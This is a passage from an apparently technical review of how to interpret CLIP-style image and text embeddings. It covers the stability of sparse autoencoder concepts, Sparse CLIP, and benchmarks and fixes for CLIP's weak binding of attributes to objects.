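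They then trained five BatchTopK SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, each with 4,096 concepts and a different random seed. To compare two dictionaries, they paired every vector in one with a vector in the other so that the total similarity was as high as possible:

$$\text{stability}(D,D') = \max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{4096}\sum_{j} d_j\cdot d'_{\pi(j)}$$

Here $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing, so two identical dictionaries score 1 even if their concepts come in a different order. The five runs averaged only 0.16.

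Papadimitriou and colleagues also measured how much the SAE uses each concept by taking the concept's average weight over the dataset, which they call its energy. The 512 concepts with the most energy carried about 99 per cent of the total weight, and the other 3,500 or so carried the rest. When the researchers compared only the top 512 concepts from each run, stability rose to 0.92.

These two figures also imply that the remaining concepts match poorly. If 512 concepts average 0.92 and all 4,096 average 0.16, the rest average 0.05 at most. Two sets of random directions would do at least as well, because with thousands of candidates, the best match for each direction would have a similarity of roughly 0.1 by chance.

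Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that SAEs are reliable for high-energy concepts, such as "red" and "two women". They also found coherent low-energy concepts, including yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, which have little energy because few photographs show them. In a photograph of a yak, though, the yak concept could be one of the heaviest in the code. An explanation of a decision about that photograph would then depend on a direction that another training run might not find. The 99 per cent figure is for the whole dataset, so the stable share of any particular description could be lower.

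To test whether the concepts merely reflect the training data, the researchers varied the ratio of images to text from 5:1 to 1:5. The high-energy concepts stayed in similar places on two-dimensional maps of the dictionary. All the mixtures came from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so this test shows little about which concepts would appear with medical scans or product photographs.

The 2026 evidence from language models is less encouraging. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations inside three language models, using 5 million to 500 million tokens (pieces of text). They counted a feature as recovered if its encoder vector and its dictionary vector both picked the same partner in the 500-million-token SAE, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 each time. These are the results for the Gemma-2-2B model:

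| Training tokens | BatchTopK features recovered | ReLU features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The SAEs trained on only 25 or 50 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't indicate that an SAE has found the features another run would find.

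This experiment varied the amount of data but not the random seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. This suggests that the runs started from the same random weights, in which case runs with different starting weights might agree less. One of the pairs, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, matches words about cancer and medical research with mathematical expressions and code, which suggests that moderately similar features can have unrelated meanings.

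Ghosh and colleagues also cite two studies of random seeds in language models. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carry little of the signal and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. On that account, each run finds the same subspaces but different axes within them. If the same is true of CLIP, an auditor could rely on the subspaces but not on the names of individual features. Neither study showed this for image embeddings, and both used different architectures and far more data.

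### Whether the stable part is more than a basis

The case for large dictionaries rests on the sparse version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which an embedding space has many more concept directions than dimensions. The stability results don't support this claim. SigLIP2 embeddings have at least 768 dimensions, which is more than the 512 stable directions, and the thousands of further directions fail to recur. The 512 is a cut-off on a ranked list, and it matches the width of the smaller CLIP models only by coincidence.

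Still, the stable directions are better evidence for concepts than an arbitrary set of axes would be. If the runs had shared only a 512-dimensional subspace, with random axes in each run, the best pairing would have had an average similarity of little more than 0.1. A similarity of 0.92 means that the individual directions recur, which fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that CLIP's embeddings have preferred directions. However, singular vectors also recur, and those mixed furniture with animals, so recurrence doesn't make a direction readable.

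Kubaty and colleagues tested directly whether a basis is enough. Their method, CEDAR, learns a rotation $U$ of the embedding space and no extra directions. It subtracts the mean $b$, rotates, keeps the $k$ coordinates with the largest absolute values, and rotates back. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

$$\min_U\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert x - \big(U^{-1}\,\Pi_k(U(x-b)) + b\big)\Big\rVert_1$$

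where $\Pi_k$ sets all but $k$ coordinates to zero and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Like Varimax, CEDAR looks for axes on which each image has a few large coordinates. It starts with $k$ equal to the full width and gradually lowers it to about ten.

They compared CEDAR's 768 directions with SAEs that had 6,144, using the same CLIP model and ImageNet photographs. For each method, they removed weak activations until the reconstruction left a fixed share of the variation unexplained, then counted the active directions per image:

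| Method | Directions available | Active at 25% unexplained | Active at 30% | Active at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 6,144 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| TopK SAE | 6,144 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 6,144 | 8.1 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| CEDAR | 768 | 11.5 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| ReLU SAE | 6,144 | 27.3 | 13.7 | 6.8 |

Kubaty and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent entanglement comes from reading the embedding along the wrong axes. The table partly supports this. With 30 or 35 per cent left unexplained, CEDAR, which is a plain rotation, needs about as many directions as a Matryoshka SAE that has eight times as many to choose from. But the best SAE needs only about a third to three fifths as many as CEDAR, so a larger set of directions does reduce the number needed. This is so even though the comparison favours CEDAR, which was trained with about ten active coordinates, while the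 BatchTopK and TopK SAEs were trained with 32 and 64 and had most of those removed afterwards.

The absolute counts are harder to trust. Jacquier and colleagues needed 32 units to leave 22.5 per cent unexplained, which is hard to reconcile with only four units leaving 25 per cent unexplained. Differences in training and in the method of selecting active units may explain some of the gap.

CEDAR loses no information if all 768 coordinates are kept, because a rotation can be undone. But a readable description keeps only about ten of them, so it loses information like any other method. CEDAR's coordinates can also be negative. A coordinate of −0.4 on the "printer" axis may be among the ten largest in absolute value, but the name describes only the positive end. SAEs avoid this problem because their activations can't go below zero.

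In small user studies, people preferred CEDAR's lists of concepts to those of the Matryoshka SAE. One study asked 23 people to compare the lists for eight images, and another asked 22 people to pick out the relevant concepts. Both used embeddings from a different model, CoCa. Each method names its directions by the nearest word, so the results depend on the labels as much as on the directions. Like the SpLiCE user study, these studies tested only whether a word suits the picture.

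### Concepts for images and concepts for text

One might expect an SAE trained on both images and text to learn one concept for bananas that fires for photographs of bananas and for the word. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that this is rare. They gave each concept a modality score, the share of its activation that comes from images:

$$\text{modality score}_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[c_j]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[c_j]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[c_j]}$$

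In all four models, most concepts scored close to 0 or close to 1. Weighted by energy, almost all of them did.

Many of these concepts encode more than "this is an image", because their directions are nearly perpendicular to the modality gap. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by using each dictionary vector as a classifier to separate images from text, and many did hardly better than guessing.

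They trace the apparent contradiction to the selection step. As an invented example, suppose surfing adds 0.35 to a unit's activation, being a photograph adds 0.05, and being a caption subtracts 0.05. The activation is then 0.40 for a surfing photograph and 0.30 for its caption. If an activation must be above 0.36 to be among the $k$ largest, the unit fires for the photograph and gets a weight of exactly zero for the caption. Across all embeddings, activations might differ by several tenths for reasons unrelated to modality, so a difference of 0.10 would be a poor way to tell photographs from captions. With the threshold, though, that small difference determines whether the unit fires at all, so the SAE needs another unit for captions about surfing.

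This explains the concepts that lie across the modality gap, but many of the high-energy concepts separate images from text almost perfectly, and at least some of those probably encode the gap. As Papadimitriou and colleagues write the model, the decoder adds up weighted dictionary vectors without a centre $b$, so the concepts also have to rebuild the large mean vectors of the images and the captions. Subtracting each modality's mean before training would remove that need and show how much of the 99 per cent of energy in the top 512 concepts goes into rebuilding these two constant vectors.

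To find which image concepts belong with which text concepts, Papadimitriou and colleagues define a bridge score for image concept $i$ and text concept $j$:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[c_i^{\text{image}}\,c_j^{\text{text}}\big]\;(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The average is over photographs paired with their own captions. The score is high if the two concepts often fire for the same pair and their directions are similar. In the paper's examples, a text concept for bananas is linked to image concepts for bananas on tables, in hands and cut into pieces, and an image concept for surfboards is linked to a cluster of captions. The score doesn't correct for how often each concept fires, so two very common concepts can score highly even if they have little to do with each other.

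A reader of an embedding who types "surfboard" into the text encoder to see which unit fires may find the text unit, which never fires for photographs. Comparing the directions or using the bridge score is safer.

### How pure a concept is

Looking at the top images for thousands of units takes too long, so researchers score them automatically. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another. A separate image encoder, DINOv2, supplies the similarity $s_{nm}$ between images $n$ and $m$. With each unit's activations rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is a weighted average over pairs of images:

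$$\text{MS}_j = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_{nj}\,a_{mj}\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_{nj}\,a_{mj}}$$

Suppose a unit has activations of 1 for two photographs of koalas and 0.2 for a teapot. If the koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the teapot, the score is $(0.9+0.02+0.02)/1.4$, or 0.67. The weak response to the teapot lowers the score by about a quarter, from 0.9. Jacquier and colleagues write the formula this way, as a weighted average. Pach and colleagues print it divided by the total number of pairs, which would limit a unit that fires for 1 per cent of images to a score of about 0.0001, so their reported scores of up to 1 must come from the weighted average.

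The scores agree fairly well with human judgement. Pach and colleagues showed 71 people pairs of image sets and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer matched the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 94 per cent when the two scores differed by 0.8 or more, but only 56 per cent when they differed by less than 0.1.

On CLIP's final embedding, the best raw coordinate scored 0.01. The best unit of a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.57 when the SAE had as many units as the embedding has coordinates, 0.81 with eight times as many, and 1.00 with 64 times as many. Even the narrowest SAE did much better than the raw coordinates, which is further evidence that much of the gain comes from a change of axes.

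The contrast with raw coordinates is less impressive than it looks. A raw coordinate has some value for every image, and after rescaling, most images have a weight somewhere in the middle. Its score is therefore close to the average similarity of all images, whatever its strongest images show. An SAE unit avoids this by giving most images a weight of zero. A fairer baseline would set all but the largest values of each raw coordinate to zero. An untrained encoder would also be a useful baseline, because even without training it gives photographs of snowfields or hockey rinks similar embeddings, and an SAE might find pure units for them.

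The best unit's score is also a poor guide to the others. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of units, one that fires for just two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1. Jacquier and colleagues report averages instead. For CLIP on ImageNet, the mean score fell from 0.50 with 32 active units per image to 0.42 with 128, so more detailed descriptions use less focused concepts. They measured similarity with the encoder they were explaining, which makes the test easier because images that share a direction in CLIP's space are bound to be somewhat similar there.

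Their second measure, class purity, doesn't have this problem. It is the share of the images activating a unit that belong to the unit's most common ImageNet class. For CLIP it averaged 22 per cent with 32 active units and 10 per cent with 128. That is low, but a perfectly clean unit for "dog" would also have low purity, because ImageNet has over a hundred classes of dog. The MonoSemanticity score has the same bias against broad concepts, which many explanations need. A unit for "red" fires for fire engines and strawberries, whose DINOv2 embeddings will not be similar.

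Jacquier and colleagues raised class purity from 22 to 28 per cent with 32 active units, without making reconstruction noticeably worse. They did this by penalising weak activations, which ordinary training does not reduce because the TopK step discards them. In the earlier husky example, the penalty would reduce the "snow" unit's weak response to every husky.

Purity doesn't show that a model uses a unit's concept. Pach and colleagues partly tested this with LLaVA, a vision–language model built on CLIP. When they set one SAE unit inside CLIP's image encoder to a chosen value, the unit's concept appeared in or disappeared from LLaVA's answers. However, LLaVA takes patch vectors as input, so this is only indirect evidence about decisions made from the final embedding.

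### Training CLIP to be sparse

An SAE has to work with whatever embedding CLIP produces, and ordinary CLIP's training doesn't favor coordinates that line up with concepts. The loss depends only on dot products, which stay the same when all the image and text vectors are rotated together. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) removed this freedom to rotate by training a new model that replaces negative numbers in the embedding with zero and makes the embedding 72 times wider, with 55,296 numbers instead of 768. It added no reconstruction loss and no limit on how many numbers could be active.

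Sparsity follows from the matching task. When no coordinate is negative, two embeddings have zero similarity only if they share no active coordinates. Training pushes unrelated images and captions apart, and so towards using different coordinates. An image and its own caption have to be similar, so they must share some active coordinates. This should also favour coordinates that respond to both images and text. Qin and colleagues give a more formal reason, citing an earlier proof that contrastive learning with non-negative vectors is equivalent to factorising a matrix into non-negative parts.

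They trained two sparse versions of a large CLIP model on 2.2 billion image–text pairs, and an ordinary one for comparison. CLIP multiplies similarities by a factor equal to one divided by the temperature. They made one sparse version sparser than the other by setting a lower cap on this factor.

| | Ordinary | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active coordinates | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
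| Average of six general datasets, including ImageNet | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Average of six fine-grained datasets | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Right image ranked first for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Right caption ranked first for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Qin and colleagues say that a model can be made interpretable without losing accuracy. Their classification results support this, apart from a loss of about one point on ImageNet, but in search the sparser model lost 3.7 points when looking for images and 5.7 when looking for captions. They suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, whereas MS-COCO captions often mention several. The sparse models did better at classifying single objects cut out of a scene, which fits that explanation. The wider embedding also makes the image encoder 14 per cent larger, and they leave open whether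 the extra parameters or the sparsity produced the gains.

Most coordinates in the sparser model respond to both images and text, unlike those in the SAEs of Papadimitriou and colleagues. This makes them easier to name, because the words that activate a coordinate most can serve as its label. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and compared each coordinate's top words with its top images. The "dog" coordinate responded to photographs of dogs, logos and pictures of the written word. Another responded to British money, buildings and food, and its top words were mostly names of cities. Qin and colleagues report that words and images matched for most coordinates, but they don't give a figure.

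They also scored purity with a measure called Clarity, the average similarity between images that activate a coordinate, not weighted by activation strength. They measured similarity with an ordinary CLIP encoder. On ImageNet, the sparser model scored 0.559, two publicly available SAEs scored 0.519 and 0.521, and random pairs of photographs scored 0.485. The sparser model's lead over random pairs is small, though about twice that of the SAEs. The threshold for counting an image as activating a coordinate was very low, which pulls all the scores towards the baseline set by random pairs. The SAEs also came from other CLIP models, so the difference may not be due to the training method alone.

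Qin and colleagues saved the model at several stages of training, so they could track how a coordinate changed. One coordinate responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham. A coordinate's final meaning may therefore depend on when training stopped, and a second model trained from different random weights might not have a Beckham coordinate at all. SAEs raise the same question about stability, but it is harder to test here because repeating the run means training CLIP again.

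Finally, they connected the sparser model to a language model and changed individual coordinates before passing them on. Turning off the coordinates for the correct label moved the answers away from it, and turning on those for another label moved the answers towards that one. Making large changes to many coordinates made the answers break down, so they settled on changing one or two at a time.

A typical ImageNet photograph still activates 344 coordinates in the sparser model, over ten times as many concepts as Bhalla and colleagues considered readable. The method also applies only to models trained this way, so an organisation that already makes decisions from ordinary CLIP embeddings would have to replace the encoder, recompute its stored vectors and retrain its classifiers before it could read the coordinates.

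## Why the embedding loses track of which attribute belongs to which object

If an embedding were an exact sum of concept vectors, a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere would have the same embedding as one of a blue cube and a red sphere. SpLiCE would describe both as "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere", so a reader couldn't tell which picture the words described. Linking attributes to objects is called binding, and researchers compare a model that fails at it to a bag of words.

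CLIP behaves much like a bag of words when it compares a picture with a caption. Yet its image and text embeddings each contain a good deal of information about which attribute belongs to which object. The two encoders represent this information differently, so comparing their outputs mostly misses it.

### What an exact sum leaves out

In the invented example that illustrated ideal words, the embedding of a red car is at (2, 2), a red house at (2, 0), a blue car at (0, 2) and a blue house at (0.4, 0). Suppose the embedding of a scene is the sum of the embeddings of its objects. Then a scene with a red car and a blue house is at (2.4, 2), and a scene with a blue car and a red house is at (2, 2). If the blue house were at (0, 0), the concept vectors would add exactly, and both scenes would be at (2, 2).

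In general, the vector for an object of type $o$ with attribute $a$ is

$$u_{(a,o)} = m + d_a + d_o + e_{(a,o)}$$

where $m$ is the mean, $d_a$ and $d_o$ are the ideal words, and $e_{(a,o)}$ is specific to the combination. Two scenes with swapped attributes contain the same ideal words, so they can differ only in the $e$ terms. For someone testing whether concept vectors add up, $e$ is the error. For binding, it is the only part that helps.

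If an encoder added one vector for "red on the left", another for "cube on the left", and so on, the two scenes would have different embeddings, but a linear probe still couldn't read the cube's colour from them. The probe would have to use the left-hand colour if the cube is on the left and the right-hand colour otherwise, and a weighted sum can't express that condition. A linear probe that gets the cube's colour right wherever the cube stands is therefore evidence of $e$ terms.

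This is consistent with the theorem that classifiers can handle every new combination only if concept vectors add exactly. The theorem applies to the part of the embedding that single-concept probes use, and the $e$ terms can lie in other directions.

### The first tests

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark with more than 50,000 test cases. In the attribute test, the model is given a photograph and chooses between two captions, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. It scored 63 per cent on relations, with pairs such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". When the choice was between the real caption and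 four scrambled versions of it, CLIP chose correctly 46 per cent of the time on MS-COCO and 59 per cent on Flickr30k, where guessing would score 20.

Even these scores may flatter CLIP, because nobody needs the photograph to reject an open cat and a crouched door.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also asked why earlier tests had missed the problem. When they shuffled the words of every caption in two standard search benchmarks, most models lost little accuracy. The same happened when they instead cut the images into pieces and rearranged them. Few captions in an ordinary photograph collection share the same words in a different arrangement, so knowing what is in a picture is usually enough to find it.

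In *Does CLIP bind concepts?* (2022), Lewis, Nayak and colleagues used more controlled scenes, with two objects and known attributes. CLIP failed to match these scenes to captions. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh point out in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) that this experiment tested binding together with the ability to recognise combinations absent from the training data. A model might have one ability without the other.

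### Newer models

SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, uses more fluent false captions. Its swap test exchanges two objects or two attributes within a caption. SugarCrepe++ adds a second true caption and counts an answer as correct only if both true captions score higher than the false one. Random scores would meet this criterion a third of the time. A text-only version tests the text encoder by itself.

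Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, ran these tests on many models. Here are some of the swap results:

| Model | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | SugarCrepe++, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 62.7% | 45.7% | 27.4% |
| SigLIP | 65.8% | 48.0% | 34.7% |
| SigLIP, larger version | 72.8% | 55.6% | 42.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 71.9% | 57.9% | 42.0% |
| CLIPS, a larger CLIP-style model | 77.8% | 59.4% | 44.3% |

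Newer and larger models do better, but none is reliable. On SugarCrepe++, the best model still fails on two swaps in five. The text-only scores are low, probably because a swapped caption has almost the same words as the original, while a true paraphrase has different ones.

The image encoder may capture more information than the comparison between image and caption embeddings uses. When Pham and colleagues connected SigLIP's frozen image encoder to a language model and used that model to score the captions, the SugarCrepe score rose from 65.8 to 77.0 per cent. However, the language model in such a system normally receives the grid of patch vectors, and it also processes the caption instead of SigLIP's text encoder, so the gain doesn't show what the single image embedding contains.

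### Reading the pairing from one kind of embedding

Koishigarina and colleagues separated the two possible causes, missing information and a faulty comparison, by training linear probes separately on image embeddings and text embeddings. Each probe predicted an attribute of one object, such as the colour of the cube in a scene with a cube and a sphere. They used three sets of computer-generated scenes: CLEVR, which has simple shapes, and PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE, which have animals with different colours or textures. In PUG:SPAR, attributes go with particular sides of the picture, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. The researchers made PUG:SPARE to remove that shortcut.

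| Scenes | Probe on images | Probe on text | Choosing the right caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the last column, CLIP had to choose between the true caption and one with swapped attributes, and its accuracy was close to chance. The probes were nearly always right.

The paper compares the probes with a guessing score of 0.12 for eight colours. This baseline is too low, because a probe that could detect which two colours were in the scene, but not which object had which, would score about 0.5. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders from scratch to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes scored 0.66 on these encoders' image embeddings and 0.85 on their text embeddings. The text score is well above 0.5, so much of the pairing in text survives even in an encoder that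 wasn't trained to preserve it. The paper nevertheless concludes that such encoders lack the structure needed for binding.

Another experiment is better evidence that CLIP's training matters. Each image contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half also had one red sphere. Every image therefore contained green, red, spheres and cubes, so a list of these concepts can't show which images had the red sphere. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere more than 80 per cent of the time in images with up to 35 objects. An untrained encoder did no better than guessing, and neither did CLIP when it compared the images with captions.

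In CLEVR, the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 0.9 for scenes with two objects to around 0.6 for scenes with many. The text probes stayed above 0.8, perhaps because each object in a caption has its own words, whereas objects in a picture can overlap.

SpLiCE describes an image with a list of words, which it chooses by comparing the image embedding with text vectors. This comparison is the step that fails to match attributes to objects, so the list can miss a pairing that the image embedding contains. A classifier trained on labelled image embeddings could use that pairing, and someone using the word list to explain the classifier's decision would not see it.

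### A matrix that repairs the comparison

If both embeddings contain the pairing but in different directions, turning one set of directions into the other should help. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and replaced its dot product $x\cdot t$ with

$$x\cdot (A\,t)$$

where $A$ is a matrix that they trained with swapped captions as extra wrong answers. They call the result LABCLIP. On new CLEVR scenes, it chose the right caption 95 per cent of the time, up from 58. On PUG:SPARE, accuracy rose from 50 to 94 per cent. The matrix also made the probe weights for text more like those for images, raising their cosine similarity on CLEVR from 0.20 to 0.75. An organisation could apply such a matrix to its search queries without recomputing any stored image vectors.

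The gains were much smaller with photographs. Accuracy on ARO's attribute test rose from 63 to 69 per cent. On SugarCrepe's swap test, it rose from 62 to 74 per cent after training on MS-COCO, and to 68 per cent after training on a different collection.

The small number of objects in the artificial scenes may explain the difference. CLEVR's eight colours and three shapes make only 24 kinds of object. $A$ has 589,824 entries, more than enough to match 24 image vectors with 24 text vectors one by one, without any general rule for combining a colour with a shape. The new test scenes presumably contained only kinds of object that were also in the training scenes, because a probe can't learn to answer "red" for cubes without a red cube in its training data.

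### Scenes as sums of objects

The same three researchers then examined how CLIP represents the pairing. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, estimated a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it. They tested whether the embedding of a two-object scene is close to the sum of its two object vectors, and compared this with a sum of vectors for the separate concepts. They also repeated the calculation with a separate average for each position. This is the share of the variation that each sum explains ($R^2$), with PUG:SPARE as the image data:

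| Encoder | Objects | Objects, by position | Concepts | Concepts, by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, images | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Untrained, text | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Untrained, images | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

Once position is included, moving from concepts to objects adds only 8 points for text and 13 for images. Those points include the $e$ terms, which carry the pairing of attributes with objects. A description can therefore reconstruct most of an embedding and still lose that pairing.

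To check this, Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from the embeddings and trained new probes on the remainder. Accuracy at identifying single concepts fell from 1.00 to 0.06 for text and from 0.94 to 0.05 for images. But the probes could still identify whole objects, with accuracies of 0.99 for text and 0.85 for images.

The remainder identifies every red object but has no common direction for "red". The $e$ terms of all the red objects average to zero, so each red object has its own direction. Searching the remainder with a concept direction for "red" would therefore find nothing, even though anyone who can identify a red cube from it knows that something red is present.

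### Replacing one object in a scene

If a scene is a sum of objects, subtracting one object vector and adding another should change the scene accordingly:

$$\tilde{x} = x - u_{\text{red cube}} + u_{\text{green cube}}$$

When CLIP's embedding of a CLEVR scene was edited, the nearest real embedding was always that of the intended scene. The edits still worked 97 per cent of the time with object vectors estimated from pictures of single objects.

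These results cover only scenes whose objects differ in both colour and shape. When the objects shared a colour or shape, as with a red cube and a red sphere, the success rate fell from 100 to 38 per cent. With vectors from single-object pictures, it fell from 97 to 8 per cent. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the two objects' contributions to the embedding overlap, so removing one also damages the other. Anyone testing a decision by editing an embedding would first need to check for such overlaps.

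They also tried 625 computer-generated images that were more realistic, showing pairs of everyday objects with printed patterns, such as a striped mug beside a floral vase. The nearest embedding was the intended one for 68 per cent of the edits, which is far above the 0.16 per cent expected from guessing but well below the results for the simple shapes.

### What an untrained encoder can do

Uselis and colleagues also tested an encoder with random weights, labelled "Random". When they rebuilt PUG:SPARE scenes from its object vectors, a probe identified the objects with 0.90 accuracy. CLIP's score of 0.98 on the same test seems much less impressive compared with this baseline.

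The high score mostly reflects how the test is set up. PUG:SPARE has only 96 kinds of object, or 192 if each has one vector for the left side and one for the right. In a space of 512 dimensions, 192 random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A linear probe can then identify which two were added together, whatever the vectors mean. Averaging also removed everything else that varied between the scenes.

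Comparing the actual embeddings is fairer. On images, the untrained encoder scored 0.71 for recognising objects, while CLIP scored 0.96 in the main results and 0.88 in the appendix. On text, the untrained encoder scored 0.60 and CLIP scored 1.00. Training improves the representation of objects, but a large part of the probes' success on images doesn't require training. The gap is larger in searches for the right scene with a rebuilt vector, where the untrained encoder had a success rate of 0.25 and CLIP had 0.93.

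### A vector for every combination

The vectors for "red sphere" and "blue cube" would be more useful if we could predict the vector for "red cube" from them. Uselis and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its contents. They then tested the networks on scenes made up entirely of objects left out of the training data.

The predicted embeddings had the right concepts 97 per cent of the time for images and 100 per cent for text, but the right objects only 17 per cent of the time for images and 21 per cent for text. A bag of words would do about as well. Two colours and two shapes make four possible objects, and if their scores came in random order, the two real ones would rank in the top two one time in six. Wider networks didn't solve the problem, and two methods based on decision trees did no better.

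Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's rule for turning concepts into objects is too complex to generalise, and that CLIP in effect memorises each combination. This could explain why the comparison between images and text fails. Two encoders that used the same simple rule would produce matching embeddings for new objects, but memorising combinations separately doesn't ensure this. The evidence is indirect, because a rule that these networks can't learn might still be simple in some other form.

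Ideal words cover MIT-States with 360 vectors, but a dictionary that also records which attribute belongs to which object could need a separate vector for each of the 28,175 combinations if the $e$ terms follow no simple rule.

### Small models that learn to bind

The difficulty doesn't come from using a single vector. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of small encoders from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects, then tested them on objects left out of training. With 400 possible objects, the encoders had to be trained on about half of them before they could reliably recognise the rest. With 2,500 or more, about 30 per cent was enough. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects used in training rose from 30 to 40 per cent.

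The successful models appear to multiply concept vectors as well as add them, which helps distinguish scenes whose colours are swapped. If "red" and "cube" have the value +1, and "blue" and "sphere" have the value −1, the product is +1 for a red cube or a blue sphere, and −1 for a blue cube or a red sphere. Adding the products gives +2 for a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere, and −2 for one with a blue cube and a red sphere. The rule also gives a value for combinations that never appeared in training, which a memorised list can't do. Of the formulas the researchers tried, one that multiplies the vectors of both objects together fitted best. For CLIP, however, it recovered the concepts but almost none of the objects.

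Most of these encoders received lists of symbols, although a version trained on simple images gave similar results. Their training differed from CLIP's in that the wrong answers included objects with swapped attributes, which directly rewarded learning the pairing. The experiment shows that one vector per scene can support binding, but it doesn't show that CLIP would learn to bind just from seeing more combinations.

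### The loss, the captions or the encoders

Yuksekgonul and colleagues blame the training task. The model gains nothing from distinguishing "a red cube and a blue sphere" from "a blue cube and a red sphere" unless both captions appear in the same batch. Internet captions seldom provide such close alternatives, so this explanation concerns the data as much as the loss. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a similar account of why CLIP barely distinguishes "a dog on the grass" from "a dog not on the grass" and notes that the problem persists in larger CLIP and SigLIP models.

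Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) support this account with a theorem in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*. A good text encoder may give the same embedding to two captions that mean the same thing, such as "a white cat and a black dog play" and "a black dog and a white cat play". According to the theorem, an encoder can also give this embedding to captions that mix the two word by word, including "a white dog and a black cat play", and still reach the same minimum loss as one that understands the difference.

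Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of the two encoders training will produce. The theorem also depends on the data. If the training set contained enough photographs of white dogs with black cats, an encoder that confused the captions would have a higher loss.

They tested for the confused encoder by measuring how well text embeddings separate real captions from swapped ones. On the usual version of their scale, 0 means no separation and 2 means complete separation. The score was 1.06 without training on swapped captions and 1.91 with it, and they take the lower score as a sign that such an encoder exists. But a score of 1.06 corresponds to a classifier that is right about three times in four, and Koishigarina and colleagues used probes to recover almost perfectly which attribute belongs to which object from CLIP's text embeddings. CLIP's text encoder is therefore not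 insensitive to swaps in general.

Pham and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the encoders. An image encoder merges many patch vectors into one embedding. Probes can recover many of the links between attributes and objects from that embedding, so Pham and colleagues go too far when they argue that merging destroys all of them. Merging may still make the links harder to learn or use, especially in photographs, where LABCLIP's matrix helped much less than in artificial scenes.

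### Training with and without swapped captions

The most direct remedy is to add the missing alternatives to the training data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO, using captions with swapped words and similar-looking images as extra wrong answers. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71 per cent on ARO's attribute test, up from CLIP's 62, and picked real MS-COCO captions over scrambled ones 86 per cent of the time, up from 46. The much larger second gain suggests that NegCLIP learned to recognise odd word order more than to check captions against pictures.

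Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no substantial loss on other tasks, but Pham and colleagues later measured NegCLIP at 55.7 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 63.3 for the original CLIP. Gains from training on swapped captions may also not carry over to another test. CE-CLIP, which is also trained on altered captions, scored 74.9 per cent on SugarCrepe's swap test but 34.3 per cent on the SugarCrepe++ swap test, which is about chance.

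Pham and colleagues therefore avoided false captions. Their method, C²LIP, extracts short phrases such as "a red couch" from ordinary captions and trains SigLIP to match each phrase with its photograph. A short phrase gives the model fewer clues to the right photograph than a long caption does. Other photographs in the batch may well show a couch and something red, so the model has to learn that the couch is red. C²LIP also uses each phrase to select the relevant image patches before the encoder merges them.

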